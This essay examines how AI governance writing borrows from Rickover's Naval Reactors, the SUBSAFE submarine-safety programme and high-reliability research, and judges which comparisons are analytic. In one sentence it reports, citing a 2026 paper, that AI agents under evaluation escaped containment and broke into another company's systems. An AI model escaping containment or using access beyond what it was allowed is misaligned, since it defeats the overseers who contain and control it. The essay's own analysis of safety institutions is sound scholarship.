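# How AI governance writing invokes Rickover, Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE

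## What Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE do, and how to judge a comparison with them

Naval Reactors is the joint office of the US Navy and the US Department of Energy that controls every nuclear propulsion plant in the American fleet from design to disposal. Admiral Hyman Rickover founded it in 1948 and ran it until 1982. SUBSAFE, short for Submarine Safety, is a separate Navy programme that dates from 1963, when the submarine USS Thresher sank with everyone aboard. It certifies that a submarine is watertight and can return to the surface after some flooding.

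Writers on artificial intelligence cite both programmes, usually when discussing how companies or governments should handle frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The defence analyst Paul Scharre has written about SUBSAFE for readers worried about autonomous weapons, and others have proposed Rickover as the kind of administrator a government AI programme would need. The programmes appeal to these writers because the Navy has used a dangerous technology for decades with very few disasters. But Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE work in different ways, and in one respect in opposite ways, so a writer who recommends "the nuclear navy" as a model still has to say which practices to copy.

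### Naval Reactors

Rickover held posts at the same time in the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then controlled American nuclear technology. The double appointment gave him a base he needed outside the Navy. According to the foreword to Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990), an official history, the Navy rotated its officers from post to post and distrusted anyone who built an empire. In 1953 his fellow engineering officers tried to end his career by leaving him off the list of new admirals. The Senate withheld approval of the whole list until the Secretary of the Navy convened a special board, which promoted him. The foreword, written by someone who had worked with Rickover since the 1940s, calls Congress the real source of his power.

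Rickover was forced out in 1982, at the age of eighty-two. On 1 February that year, President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344, whose stated purpose was to preserve the structure and practices the programme had developed. The order puts one person in charge of both halves of the programme (Reagan Library, 1982). The director must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion, takes office with the President's approval and serves for eight years. The two departmental secretaries can shorten or extend that term only if both agree. The director reports to the Chief of Naval Operations and has direct access to both secretaries. Congress has since given the order the force of statute, and the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) section keeps its provisions in force "until changed by law".

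The duties listed in the order run from research through design, procurement, construction, testing, operating procedures, maintenance and refuelling to "ultimate disposition". They also cover reactor safety, including the power to write and enforce safety standards. No other department takes over at a later stage and inherits the office's bad decisions. NASA (2003), whose staff studied the office in a joint exercise with the Navy, reported that the office's engineers had to treat their recommendations as their own responsibility for the rest of their careers.

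The director's authority covers people as well as machines, with a say in the selection, training and assignment of everyone who supervises, operates or maintains a naval reactor. When NASA's team visited, the director still interviewed every officer who applied to operate one and personally made the final choice. Rickover's own interviews became famous. Williams (2026), in *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, recalls that he shortened the front legs of the candidate's chair so that the candidate slid forward, and credits the process with producing an exceptionally good corps of officers. Williams is a former submarine officer who now heads the nuclear agency within the Energy Department, and writes as an admirer. The foreword to Duncan's book is more critical. Its writer thought that the interviews served to establish Rickover's dominance and seldom touched on nuclear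 engineering, and that Rickover rejected candidates as good as those he accepted. If that is right, the interviews may have helped discipline, but they are poor evidence for any particular way of choosing staff.

Rickover also kept his own representatives in the shipyards and factories. They sent him weekly reports that nobody else saw, and the yards called them "Rickover's spies". By 2003 the practice had become routine. NASA counted about 70 headquarters staff at each of the programme's two laboratories and between 6 and 20 at each of six shipyards. The heads of these field offices wrote to the director every two weeks and spoke with the director privately at least as often. Today one would call them resident inspectors, meaning outside officials who work inside the organization they oversee.

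Naval Reactors requires its engineers and laboratories to put disagreements in writing. The laboratories must send in their technical recommendations without first finding out what headquarters would like to hear, and must include any dissenting views. An engineer at headquarters then drafts a reply and circulates it to colleagues in every discipline it touches, with a pink copy for the director. If colleagues still disagree with the draft after their section heads have met, they write a formal dissent and the director decides. The programme also reports small faults. In 1991, Congress's auditors looked at some 1,700 incident reports from its land-based reactors and found that they typically concerned matters such as blown fuses and loose wires.

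Naval Reactors is responsible for both building its reactors and keeping them safe. Its reactor safety section is one of about 25 sections and has no special veto. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an outside body, reviews the safety analyses for new designs, but the engineers responsible for pumps, valves and fuel handle safety day to day. Naval Reactors also works under unusual conditions. Its two laboratories, with about 5,500 employees in total, work only for Naval Reactors. The main contractors earn a fixed fee on top of their costs, with no bonus for finishing early, and many of the 30 to 35 critical suppliers depend on the nuclear fleet for much of their business.

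### SUBSAFE

On 10 April 1963 USS Thresher, the first boat of the Navy's most advanced class, sank on a deep test dive off the north-eastern coast of the United States. All 129 people aboard died. A court of inquiry heard 120 witnesses, according to Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?*, but the exact cause remains unknown. Rear Admiral Sullivan, who held authority over SUBSAFE's technical requirements, gave the Navy's best reconstruction to a committee of Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003).

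Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During her last stay in the shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on condition that the testing did not delay the boat. Fourteen per cent fell below standard. If the other joints were no better, more than 400 were defective. Thresher went to sea even though the yard had these test results. The Navy believes that at least one joint gave way and flooded the engine room, and that the crew could not reach the equipment needed to stop the flooding. Salt spray then shorted electrical components, the reactor shut down, and the boat lost propulsion. The last resort was to blow the water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably blocked the air lines.

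The Navy created SUBSAFE within two months and issued its certification criterion that December. In 1974, after 37 amendments, it collected the rules in a manual. The rules deliberately cover only watertight integrity and the ability to recover from flooding, and leave fire, weapons and the reactor to other programmes. Sullivan told the committee that SUBSAFE does not even cover whether the submarine can carry out its mission. For each boat, engineers draw a boundary around the structures, systems and components that those two properties depend on, and the strict rules apply inside it.

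Within SUBSAFE, certification depends on objective quality evidence, meaning recorded, checkable proof that someone did the required work to the required standard. In Sullivan's words, "Without objective quality evidence there is no basis for certification." A weld with no record is therefore uncertified, however good it is and whoever made it.

A valve in a seawater pipe illustrates the steps Sullivan describes. The contract for the valve invokes the SUBSAFE requirements, so the supplier has to document the material. The shipyard inspects the valve on arrival, then controls its storage and handling so that the correct part goes in the correct place. A worker from an organization the Navy has authorized to do SUBSAFE work installs the valve, records the work and signs. Inspectors examine the welds without damaging them, and the yard tests the pipe under water pressure. Each step adds a form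 to the file. If a result misses the specification, only a technical specialist with formal authority over that field can approve the exception. Independent reviewers go through the evidence, and both the yard and a government supervisor there formally state that the work complies. Auditors then examine a planned sample of all the SUBSAFE work on the boat, and may check this valve and its papers.

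The boat now needs a certificate to begin sea trials, then a second review and decision before it can operate without restrictions. Three offices at the Naval Sea Systems Command, the Navy's ship engineering command, take part. The programme manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, presents the evidence to a senior certifying official. A representative of the technical authority, which sets the requirements, must attend and concur, as must the office that audits SUBSAFE work. Any of them can halt the process until someone resolves the problem. This is the standard example of an independent technical authority, a body that sets and enforces technical requirements and does not answer to the managers responsible for cost and schedule. Naval Reactors, by contrast, puts design, safety and programme management under a single head.

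Controls on the valve continue after the submarine is delivered. If a mechanic opens it five years later, a procedure called re-entry control requires a written description of the job and signatures from the people who authorize, perform and certify it. These records are added to the valve's file, which the Navy keeps for the life of the submarine. Inspectors also check periodically for wear. A second kind of audit examines organizations instead of submarines, and covers private shipyards, the fleet and the command's own headquarters.

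According to *Naval sea systems command submarine safety (SUBSAFE) program* (Sullivan, Iwanowicz and colleagues, 2005), a submarine that loses its certification may not submerge until it regains it. This rule makes the forms more than ordinary bureaucracy, because it gives the people who most want the boat at sea the strongest reason to keep its records in order.

The Navy has also had to extend the method to software. Its Seawolf and Virginia class submarines use fly-by-wire steering, in which computers carry the helmsman's commands to the rudder and diving planes. Weld records cannot show that such a system will work correctly. In 2004 the Navy issued a separate certification programme for it. NAVSEA's *Engineering and Technical Oversight* (2019) describes the programme as a supplement to the traditional certifications that addresses software-driven functions and the electronics that run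 them. It covers design, development, testing, first certification and every later change. It assures only that the steering system will not cause an accident or prevent the boat from recovering from flooding or a jammed control surface, which is as narrow an assurance as SUBSAFE's.

This is the closest thing in the naval record to a direct precedent for AI, and AI writers could make more of it. The Navy did not consider inspecting hardware sufficient once computers had control. But this does not show that the same approach would work for a large AI model, since engineers can test steering software against a short list of things it must do and must never do.

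### The record and its blemishes

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. From 1963 until Sullivan's testimony forty years later it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men. Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to causes that SUBSAFE would not have prevented. The Oxford University Press blog essay *Innovation and safety in high-risk organizations* gives the cause as unknown, and if that is right, nobody can be very sure what certification would have done. Both accounts are consistent with the Navy's main claim, repeated in a later NAVSEA article, that it has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine.

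At the old rate the Navy would have lost about thirteen boats in those forty years, but SUBSAFE does not explain all of the improvement. Over the same period the Navy replaced its diesel boats with nuclear ones, and the earlier figures cover two world wars, when building and training were hurried. The Soviet fleet allows a rough comparison among nuclear submarines. According to the Oxford University Press essay, at least fifteen Soviet accidents after 1963 destroyed a boat or badly damaged its reactor. The essay attributes the American advantage partly to open communication and Rickover's influence, and partly to caution. The Soviets tried several radical designs at once and closed much of the performance gap, while the Americans modified existing designs. This caution slowed American innovation, which the United States could accept because it was already ahead.

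In July 2003, NASA reported that naval reactors had run for more than 5,400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without a reactor accident. Williams writes that the Navy's nuclear-powered ships had steamed over 179 million miles by 2026, up from 128 million in NASA's report, with no reactor accident or release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment.

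The Navy's 5,400 reactor-years without a reactor accident are a very good record, but they do not show that accidents cannot happen. A standard statistical rule says that if an event has not happened in *n* trials, one can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below 3/*n*, which here means fewer than one accident per 1,800 reactor-years. The Navy had 103 reactors in 2003. A fleet of that size with an accident rate right at the limit would have an accident about every seventeen years, and would still have about one chance in twenty of a clean record after 5,400 reactor-years. The record also counts only reactor accidents, so it excludes the loss of Thresher, even though her reactor shut down during the sequence of events that sank her.

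SUBSAFE has also decayed at least once. After a run of incidents and bad audits in the mid-1980s, the Navy's chief engineer commissioned a review by senior specialists, which became more urgent when the space shuttle Challenger was lost in January 1986. The Navy had not lost a certified submarine in more than twenty years, and the reviewers found that this success had made people complacent. Some had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy had set up an independent office for submarine safety and quality assurance in 1985, as the problems were emerging. Outsiders now admire this office, but SUBSAFE had earned its reputation before the office existed.

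Two later scandals raised doubts about the quality of the programmes' evidence and people. In 2021 a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, pleaded guilty to fraud after falsifying strength tests on steel castings for Navy submarines for three decades. In 2014 the Navy removed at least 34 sailors from its nuclear programme for cheating on qualification tests at its reactor training site in Charleston, South Carolina. The foundry case matters more for anyone who wants to borrow from SUBSAFE, because an auditor who reads only the file can't tell a false test certificate from a true one.

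### An earlier transfer, to NASA

NASA looked to these programmes before AI writers did. It began studying the Navy's methods in August 2002 and gave a first account of SUBSAFE in its *NNBE Interim Report* (2002). On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up, after a piece of insulating foam had struck it during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) criticised NASA by comparing it with Naval Reactors, SUBSAFE and the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks Air Force rockets before launch. It objected that the shuttle programme controlled both its own engineering and its own safety reviews and waived requirements easily, whereas a submarine programme manager needs the consent of the people who own the requirement. The Board recommended that NASA hand technical requirements and waivers to an independent technical authority. It also praised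 Naval Reactors for seeking out minority opinions, and noted that the office had trained more than 5,000 of its own people on the lessons of NASA's Challenger accident. The Board conceded that the organizations differ in size, complexity and mission, but gave these differences little weight. When Congress took up the comparison in October, Bowman (2003), who then directed Naval Reactors, kept to its safety culture in *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science* and offered no insight into the accident itself.

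### Two theories about dangerous organizations

The Board drew on two bodies of research that AI writers also use, sometimes as if they were interchangeable with the Navy's rules. One concerns high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous, complex operations with far fewer serious accidents than one would expect. The idea comes from Berkeley researchers who studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electric power in the 1980s. The essay *High reliability organizations* quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan's summary of their view that good design and management can make an organization "significantly more rational and effective" than the individuals in it.

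Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe turned this research into five principles for managers:

- Preoccupation with failure: treat small anomalies and near misses as warnings.
- Reluctance to simplify: do not file a strange event under a familiar and harmless heading.
- Sensitivity to operations: leaders should know what is happening in the daily work.
- Commitment to resilience: prepare to keep functioning, and to recover, when something unforeseen goes wrong.
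- Deference to expertise: let the people who know most about a problem decide it, whatever their rank.

These are habits of attention. According to the same essay, they omit several things other researchers consider essential, including a safety executive with real power outside the business side of the organization. They also don't include a certificate that someone has the power to withhold, so a company could adopt all five and still have nothing that corresponds to SUBSAFE.

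Normal accident theory is the pessimistic rival. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed it from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where, he wrote, "the system caused the accident, not the operators". Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex if its parts interact in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see, and tightly coupled if each failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. He thought additional safety devices may make matters worse in such systems because they add complexity.

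If Perrow is entirely right, the naval record looks like luck, or like evidence that naval reactors are less complex or less tightly coupled than they seem. The second explanation has some support, since NASA reported that the Navy designs its plants to regulate themselves and to give operators time to respond. The Columbia Board drew on both theories. It thought high-reliability research was the better guide to the culture NASA needed, because managers who believe accidents are inevitable may accept risks they could have removed, but it took from Perrow the warning against blind faith in redundancy. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper by engineers on both theories, argues that the most effective measures remove a hazard or make it much less likely by means other than redundancy. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, devotes a chapter to SUBSAFE as an example of a successful safety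 programme.

### Telling an analytic comparison from a rhetorical one

When a text about AI mentions Rickover or SUBSAFE, a reader can ask which naval features the author borrows, which obstacles to borrowing them the author admits, and whether any of the argument depends on the comparison.

A comparison is more useful when it names the precise feature it borrows. "Safety culture", the shared habits and priorities that decide how people treat hazards and bad news, is much vaguer than a resident inspector who writes to the director every two weeks. It also matters which programme the feature comes from. An author who wants an independent regulator for AI companies will find more support in SUBSAFE's separation of powers than in Naval Reactors, where the builder regulates itself under a long-serving and technically expert head.

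The naval programmes work under conditions that AI may not share. SUBSAFE guards against a hazard that can be stated in one sentence, and its inspectors measure known properties of steel and welds. Both programmes serve one customer, and the main reactor contractors earn no bonus for speed. An author need not show that AI shares all these conditions, but should explain how the lack of any of them affects the borrowed feature.

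A comparison is analytic if it describes a mechanism, what would serve the same function in AI, and where conditions differ. Here is an invented example. "An AI company should have a signed record of every safety test on the exact model version it plans to release, and a reviewer outside the product team should block release if any record is missing. SUBSAFE treats undocumented work on a submarine the same way. The parallel is weaker than it looks because, unlike a test that measures a weld, a safety test only samples what a model might do."

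A comparison is rhetorical if it relies on the fame or record of the naval programme but uses none of its mechanisms. Here is another invented example: "Rickover's navy has run reactors for seventy years without an accident. With the same seriousness of purpose, we can build superintelligence safely."

The conclusion of a rhetorical comparison may still be true, and the same text can be analytic about audits and rhetorical about Rickover two pages later. A quick check is to remove the naval sentences and read what remains. Without them, the second example offers a hope with no argument for it. The first keeps its proposal but loses the one case of an organization treating a missing record as sufficient reason to stop, and the warning about where that case does not fit.

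## Scharre, Dietterich and the use of high-reliability research in AI safety

One idea borrowed from the Navy has passed from author to author, each keeping a different part. Paul Scharre wrote about SUBSAFE in a 2016 report on autonomous weapons and again in a 2018 book. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich used a case from the book in a short paper on AI. Later writers apply the same research on high-reliability organizations to AI companies, but most don't mention the Navy.

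### Accidents that engineering cannot remove

Scharre had led the Pentagon group that drafted American policy on autonomy in weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he asks how much more dangerous a weapon becomes when it picks and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. The answer depends mostly on how much damage the weapon can do before somebody stops it. A person who approves each attack can halt a faulty weapon after its first mistake. Without that person, the weapon may keep firing until it runs out of ammunition, and every other weapon with the same software may have the same fault. Human soldiers make mistakes too, but thousands of them are unlikely to make the same mistake at once.

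Scharre doubts that better engineering can remove such faults, because modern weapons are complex and tightly coupled and so are prone to what Perrow calls normal accidents. His main military example is the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the first case, the computer misclassified a British Tornado as an incoming missile, the equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft failed, and the operator accepted the classification. In the second, the operator responded to a false missile track by bringing the battery to readiness. The operator did not know or had forgotten that the battery would then fire by itself, and it fired a missile that hit an American F/A-18.

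Events as rare as these become likely when there are enough opportunities for them. There were sixty Patriot batteries and 41,000 coalition sorties, so there were millions of possible encounters. At that scale, a weapon that attacks a friendly aircraft only once in 10,000 encounters would still do so hundreds of times.

SUBSAFE appears near the end of the 2016 report as an example of how some organizations escape normal accidents. Scharre describes it in one sentence and quotes Rear Admiral Sullivan's testimony to Congress, including the passage on the loss of USS Scorpion, but then rejects the comparison. He writes that it is "questionable" whether the model could work for autonomous weapons, because few military communities resemble American submariners, and Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents than American ones. He says extending the same rigour to all autonomous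 weapons, across many forces and countries, would be "effectively impossible".

Scharre is candid about the obstacles to copying SUBSAFE but says little about how it works, and he does not mention objective quality evidence or certification. Without the page on SUBSAFE, he would still conclude that militaries should keep a person in the decision wherever they can. He rejects the model because too many armies would have to adopt it, but this objection has less force for frontier AI, which only a handful of companies build.

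### What makes an Aegis crew reliable

SUBSAFE plays a larger part in Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), as the main evidence that Perrow may have been too pessimistic. Scharre calls the programme "a bureaucratic and organizational solution" to normal accidents.

The book describes the Navy's record less carefully than the report does. It quotes the same testimony but replaces Sullivan's mention of Scorpion with an ellipsis. Scharre then writes that the Navy has gone over half a century without losing a submarine, and that such a loss is unprecedented since SUBSAFE began. Scorpion sank in 1968, five years after SUBSAFE began and fifty years before the book came out. That loss does not contradict the Navy's narrower claim that it has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified boat.

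Scharre then moves from submarines to Aegis, the computer system that controls the radar and weapons of more than eighty American warships. He writes that lessons from SUBSAFE and from aircraft carrier decks have informed how the Navy operates Aegis, and he visited the Aegis training centre in Virginia to see how crews work.

Months before a deployment, a ship's officers start writing rules for what the computer may do against each kind of threat. These rules can leave everything to the crew, automate part of the work, or let the computer fire unless someone stops it, a mode called Auto-Special. When the ship reaches its station, the crew runs the rules with the weapons disabled to see whether local traffic would trigger the rules. Only the captain may activate them, and any delegation of that power must be in writing. A physical key also cuts off the voltage needed to launch a missile.

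Scharre watched a crew use all this in a simulator. They switched on Auto-Special with the key still in the safe position, turned the key to let the computer fire, and turned it back as soon as the missile had launched. His first reaction was "They weren't trusting the automation at all!", but he then realized that this was the point. The Patriot crews of 2003, by contrast, chose among a few modes that other people had programmed years earlier. The captain who showed Scharre round had eighteen years' experience when he took command of his own Aegis ship, while the officer who approved the first Patriot shootdown was a 22-year-old lieutenant who had just finished training.

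On this account, the submariners and the Aegis crews share frequent practice under real conditions, a great deal of money and time, and leaders who put safety first. John Hawley, the engineering psychologist who led the Army's review of the Patriot shootdowns, told Scharre that Aegis crews also get honest feedback because they use the system at sea every day. He said their leaders are "absolutely paranoid" about another incident like the one in 1988, when the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and killed all 290 people aboard. Hawley doubted that the Army could be as rigorous with the Patriot.

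Scharre's description of Aegis is excellent, but his account of what SUBSAFE contributed is weak. He never says which SUBSAFE lessons reached the Aegis crews, and the practices he describes have little in common with SUBSAFE. He calls both communities high-reliability organizations, which obscures how differently they work. Under SUBSAFE, separate offices must agree before a submarine gets its certificate, and inspectors want a record of work already done. An Aegis captain alone decides when to activate the firing rules, and the crew depends on skill, suspicion and a key.

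Scharre does not expect high-reliability organizations to keep their good results once machines replace the people. These organizations learn from long experience of normal operations, which war does not provide. They also work among people who may cut corners but are not trying to cause an accident, whereas an enemy will look for a weakness and exploit it until a human notices. Most importantly, people supply the judgement and slack that stop one failure from leading to the next, and a fully autonomous weapon operates without them. To be safe, the weapon would have to be highly reliable by itself, and Scharre sees "no precedent" for such a machine.

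He also has doubts about human organizations. He cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied the safety of American nuclear weapons expecting high-reliability theory to explain why none had detonated by accident. Sagan found a long series of close calls and reluctantly sided with Perrow.

Only some of this applies to commercial AI. A company whose model has millions of users gets more everyday experience than any warship does, although a new model may behave differently from the one that experience came from. Hostile users look for weaknesses much as an enemy would. The point about people applies most directly to AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) when nobody reviews their actions as they happen.

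### From missile crews to AI systems

Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, took up the Aegis story in the year the book appeared. He argues that powerful technology magnifies human failures, so an AI system and the organization using it have to be highly reliable together. He sets out the five principles in an early version, whose last item is broader than deference to expertise. In it, anyone may raise an alarm and halt operations, and reports of an anomaly go to the whole organization instead of up a fixed chain. He then reports, citing Scharre, that the Navy adopted high-reliability practices on Aegis cruisers after the Vincennes disaster, and draws three lessons for AI:

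1. Engineers should build combinations of people and machines that work as high-reliability organizations. The AI should watch itself, its human colleagues and its surroundings for anomalies and near misses. It should use several different models, so that no single model's error is decisive, and it should know which person to ask for help.
2. Nobody should deploy AI where the organization around it cannot achieve high reliability.
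3. The AI should monitor the organization for overconfidence, complacency and similar failings, and should have the power to halt operations when it detects them.

The second lesson is the most useful. Dietterich's example is South Wales Police, which used face recognition at 15 public events and caught 234 people with outstanding warrants. The system also produced 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 per cent of its alarms were wrong. A police force could tolerate that at a public event, where staff have time to check every match. An officer wearing a body camera and facing someone who may be armed does not have that time, and Dietterich cannot think of any way to organize the work that would help. Before signing a contract, a buyer could ask who would catch the system's errors and how long they would have.

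Dietterich omits most of Scharre's naval detail, including SUBSAFE, the firing key, the trial runs with weapons disabled and the captain's sole authority over the rules. He calls Aegis an autonomous defence system, although in three of its four settings a person must act before it fires. He repeats only the encouraging part of Scharre's chapter, leaving out the doubts about machines operating without people.

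Dietterich's third lesson would let the AI halt the human team's operations, the reverse of the arrangement on an Aegis ship, where a sailor holds the key that stops the computer. This follows from the principle that anyone may halt operations, if the AI counts as a member of the team, and it may be a good idea, but Aegis is not evidence for it. The second lesson requires somebody to rule that an organization is not reliable enough. SUBSAFE has officials who can make that kind of decision, but Dietterich does not say who would make it.

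Other researchers have since taken the first lesson further into software. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) applies the high-reliability principles to AI agents, along with other ideas from the management of human organizations. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) matches each of the five principles to a feature of its own design, but two of the matches keep little of the original idea. It matches deference to expertise to a consensus among several model outputs. In a high-reliability organization, that principle lets the one person who understands a problem overrule everyone else, whereas a consensus overrules that person whenever the majority is wrong. It matches reluctance to simplify to splitting a task into smaller pieces, which is itself a way of simplifying it. The design may still work, but the research on aircraft carriers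 is not evidence that it does.

### From AI systems to AI companies

A second group of writers applies high-reliability research to the companies that build AI. Early examples were tentative. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020) suggested that someone might one day turn the research findings into quantitative principles for delegating work to powerful AI. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) summarized the field's answer to Perrow, that reliable organizations centralize their goals and culture but leave decisions to people on the spot.

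Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) gave organizations a more prominent place in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, listing organizational risk as one of four main sources of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, competitive races and AIs that escape human control. They argue that human factors and complex systems can raise the chance of a catastrophic accident. In their summary of the argument, they discuss organizations in general and mention no naval programme.

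Some papers from 2026 use high-reliability research mainly as an ideal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors place a company on a scale of safety cultures, from "pathological", marked by blame and denial, to "generative" or high-reliability, which looks for hidden weaknesses before they cause an incident. Auditors would find a company's place on this scale much harder to establish than a missing test record, and two honest auditors might well disagree about it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) likens its proposed rules for researchers to the high-reliability principles. It acknowledges that the theory is about organizational structure and culture, and borrows only the "ethos" of rigour and mindfulness. This use is rhetorical and relies on the fame of high-reliability research, much as some other AI governance writing relies on Rickover's.

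Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, start from failures instead. Their title comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger launch. It describes how an organization comes to accept a breach of its own safety norms because nothing has gone wrong yet. From Challenger, Three Mile Island and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners they draw four causes:

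- pressure to produce
- confidence based on past luck
- organizational structures that keep warnings from the people who could act on them
- overseers who grow too close to those they oversee

They find all four in AI companies, which treat an uneventful release as proof that their tests work and which write, run and enforce their own safety policies. They also cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped containment and broke into another company's systems.

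Barkett and colleagues propose remedies that closely resemble the Navy's. They want a safety organization that can stop a deployment and sits outside the management chain under pressure to release. They also want written objections to require written answers, much as Naval Reactors does, and new safety evidence for each new generation of models. But they argue for these measures from disasters, and they concede that their cases show how drift works, not how often it ends badly. Disasters also provide little evidence about which remedies succeed. SUBSAFE would have been a useful case to include, because its standards slipped in the 1980s and the Navy noticed and corrected this without first losing a certified boat.

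*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author works at the Naval Postgraduate School, does mention SUBSAFE. Kroll and colleagues value high-reliability research but warn against treating culture as something a company can install like an operating system. They argue that permission to raise a concern achieves little unless the organization has agreed beforehand to treat the concern as decisive. SUBSAFE works on this principle, since a missing record stops certification whatever the schedule. Kroll and colleagues do not make this connection, and use SUBSAFE only to illustrate the dangers of haste. According to their paper, Scorpion is the only ship covered by the programme that the Navy has lost, and the Navy had cut safety-critical work from her overhaul to get her back to sea sooner.

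Sullivan testified that the submarine was not certified, which fits with this only if the programme applied to her but the Navy had put off the work. The cause of her loss is unknown, so she is a shaky example of the effects of haste. Her case does show that the Navy was willing, in the programme's early years, to send a boat to sea without the certificate.

### Reliability is not the same as safety

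For their account of Scorpion, Kroll and colleagues rely on Nancy Leveson, an engineer who wrote a chapter on SUBSAFE. Leveson rejects the choice between Perrow and the high-reliability school. In *Beyond Normal Accidents*, she and her colleagues argue that high-reliability researchers confuse reliability with safety. A reliable component does what its specification requires every time, whereas a safe system avoids causing harm. Components can all work correctly and still combine to produce an accident. On the Vincennes, for instance, the Aegis computer correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. An AI model that follows every instruction is reliable in this sense but unsafe, because some instructions will be harmful.

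Leveson and her colleagues also question the evidence from admired organizations. Air traffic control has a good record partly because its designers keep aircraft far enough apart for a controller to notice a mistake and correct it, so copying the controllers' habits without that spacing would be dangerous. They think Perrow makes the opposite mistake by treating tight coupling as unavoidable, when engineers can often loosen it.

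Scharre's 2016 advice holds up well against this criticism. He argued that requiring a person to approve each attack separates one engagement from the next, like the circuit breakers that halt trading when a stock market falls. This safeguard is part of the design and does not depend on anyone's culture. His later treatment of SUBSAFE as a high-reliability organization holds up less well. Leveson admires the programme for its narrow purpose, demand for verifiable evidence and separation of powers, whereas Scharre's general description of high-reliability organizations is about trained people who are mindful of failure and learn from near misses. A company could fit that description and still have nobody who can refuse a certificate. AI researchers have had access to this criticism since at least 2022, when *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* listed it among its references.

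Leveson's approach is also hard to apply to frontier AI. It begins by naming the losses to prevent and the conditions that lead to them, which for SUBSAFE meant flooding and a failure to surface. Kroll and colleagues follow this approach and insist on examining a particular deployed system, including the people and incentives around it, instead of a model's benchmark scores. A hospital could do that for a diagnostic tool, but the developer of a general-purpose model does not know most of the uses its customers will find. Kroll and colleagues also set aside the question of catastrophe from AI as such, which they regard as a distraction from harms in real systems. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside are worried about such a catastrophe, so the two groups can agree that organizations matter and still disagree about what an organization should guard against.

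### Decisions made before anyone operates the system

Scharre and Dietterich mostly look at the people who use a system. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Ding (2024) argues that the decisive mistakes may have been made decades before those people use it. The American military has usually bought software by the waterfall method, in which officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and writes the program, and users first give feedback during final testing, when changes are slow and expensive. Ding expects this method to produce confusing displays, miss weaknesses that users would have spotted, and leave known faults unrepaired.

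His explanation differs from the two older ones in where it tells an investigator to look:

| Explanation | Whose decisions matter most | When | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | The military organization running the system | During design and in operation | Parts interact in ways nobody foresaw |
| High-reliability organizations | The military organization running the system | After delivery, in training and daily use | Operators let a mistake grow |
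| Ding's software development theory | Contractors and senior procurement officials | Often years before delivery | A predictable problem goes unrepaired |

Ding tests these explanations by process tracing: he works out how events would unfold under each theory, then checks this against the evidence in each case. He looks especially for evidence that only his own theory would predict. His sources include declassified documents, an archived online forum on computer risks, and interviews with people who built and tested the systems. He deliberately chose accidents that others cite as typical of the two older theories, which makes the test harder for his own.

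The Vincennes case is the most striking. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, wanted the Aegis display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Jaffe had served in Vietnam on ships with earlier versions of such equipment. By his own account, he ended up screaming at his boss and lost the argument. Without that indicator, operators had to compare altitudes taken at different times and do the arithmetic themselves during a battle. Jaffe also recalls that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. These are his own memories of an argument he lost, but Ding also cites a report by Congress's auditors, who had finished their interviews before the accident and found serious limitations in the testing of Aegis. The 153-page official investigation of the shootdown refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions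 RCA.

Ding counts three Patriot incidents, adding one in which an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked on to the aircraft. The system's trouble recognizing friendly aircraft had shown up in training, and Ding argues that it persisted because of how the Army and the contractor Raytheon developed the software. He grants that the false missile track in the F/A-18 case fits Perrow's theory better.

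The third accident is the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain with an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy had not consulted its own human factors specialists on the ship's new touch-screen steering system. Crews surveyed afterwards overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. The captain had taken to running the system in backup mode, partly because he could not understand some of the automatic functions. This mode removed built-in safeguards. High-reliability researchers tend to praise experienced people who work around a bad procedure, but here the workaround made an accident more likely.

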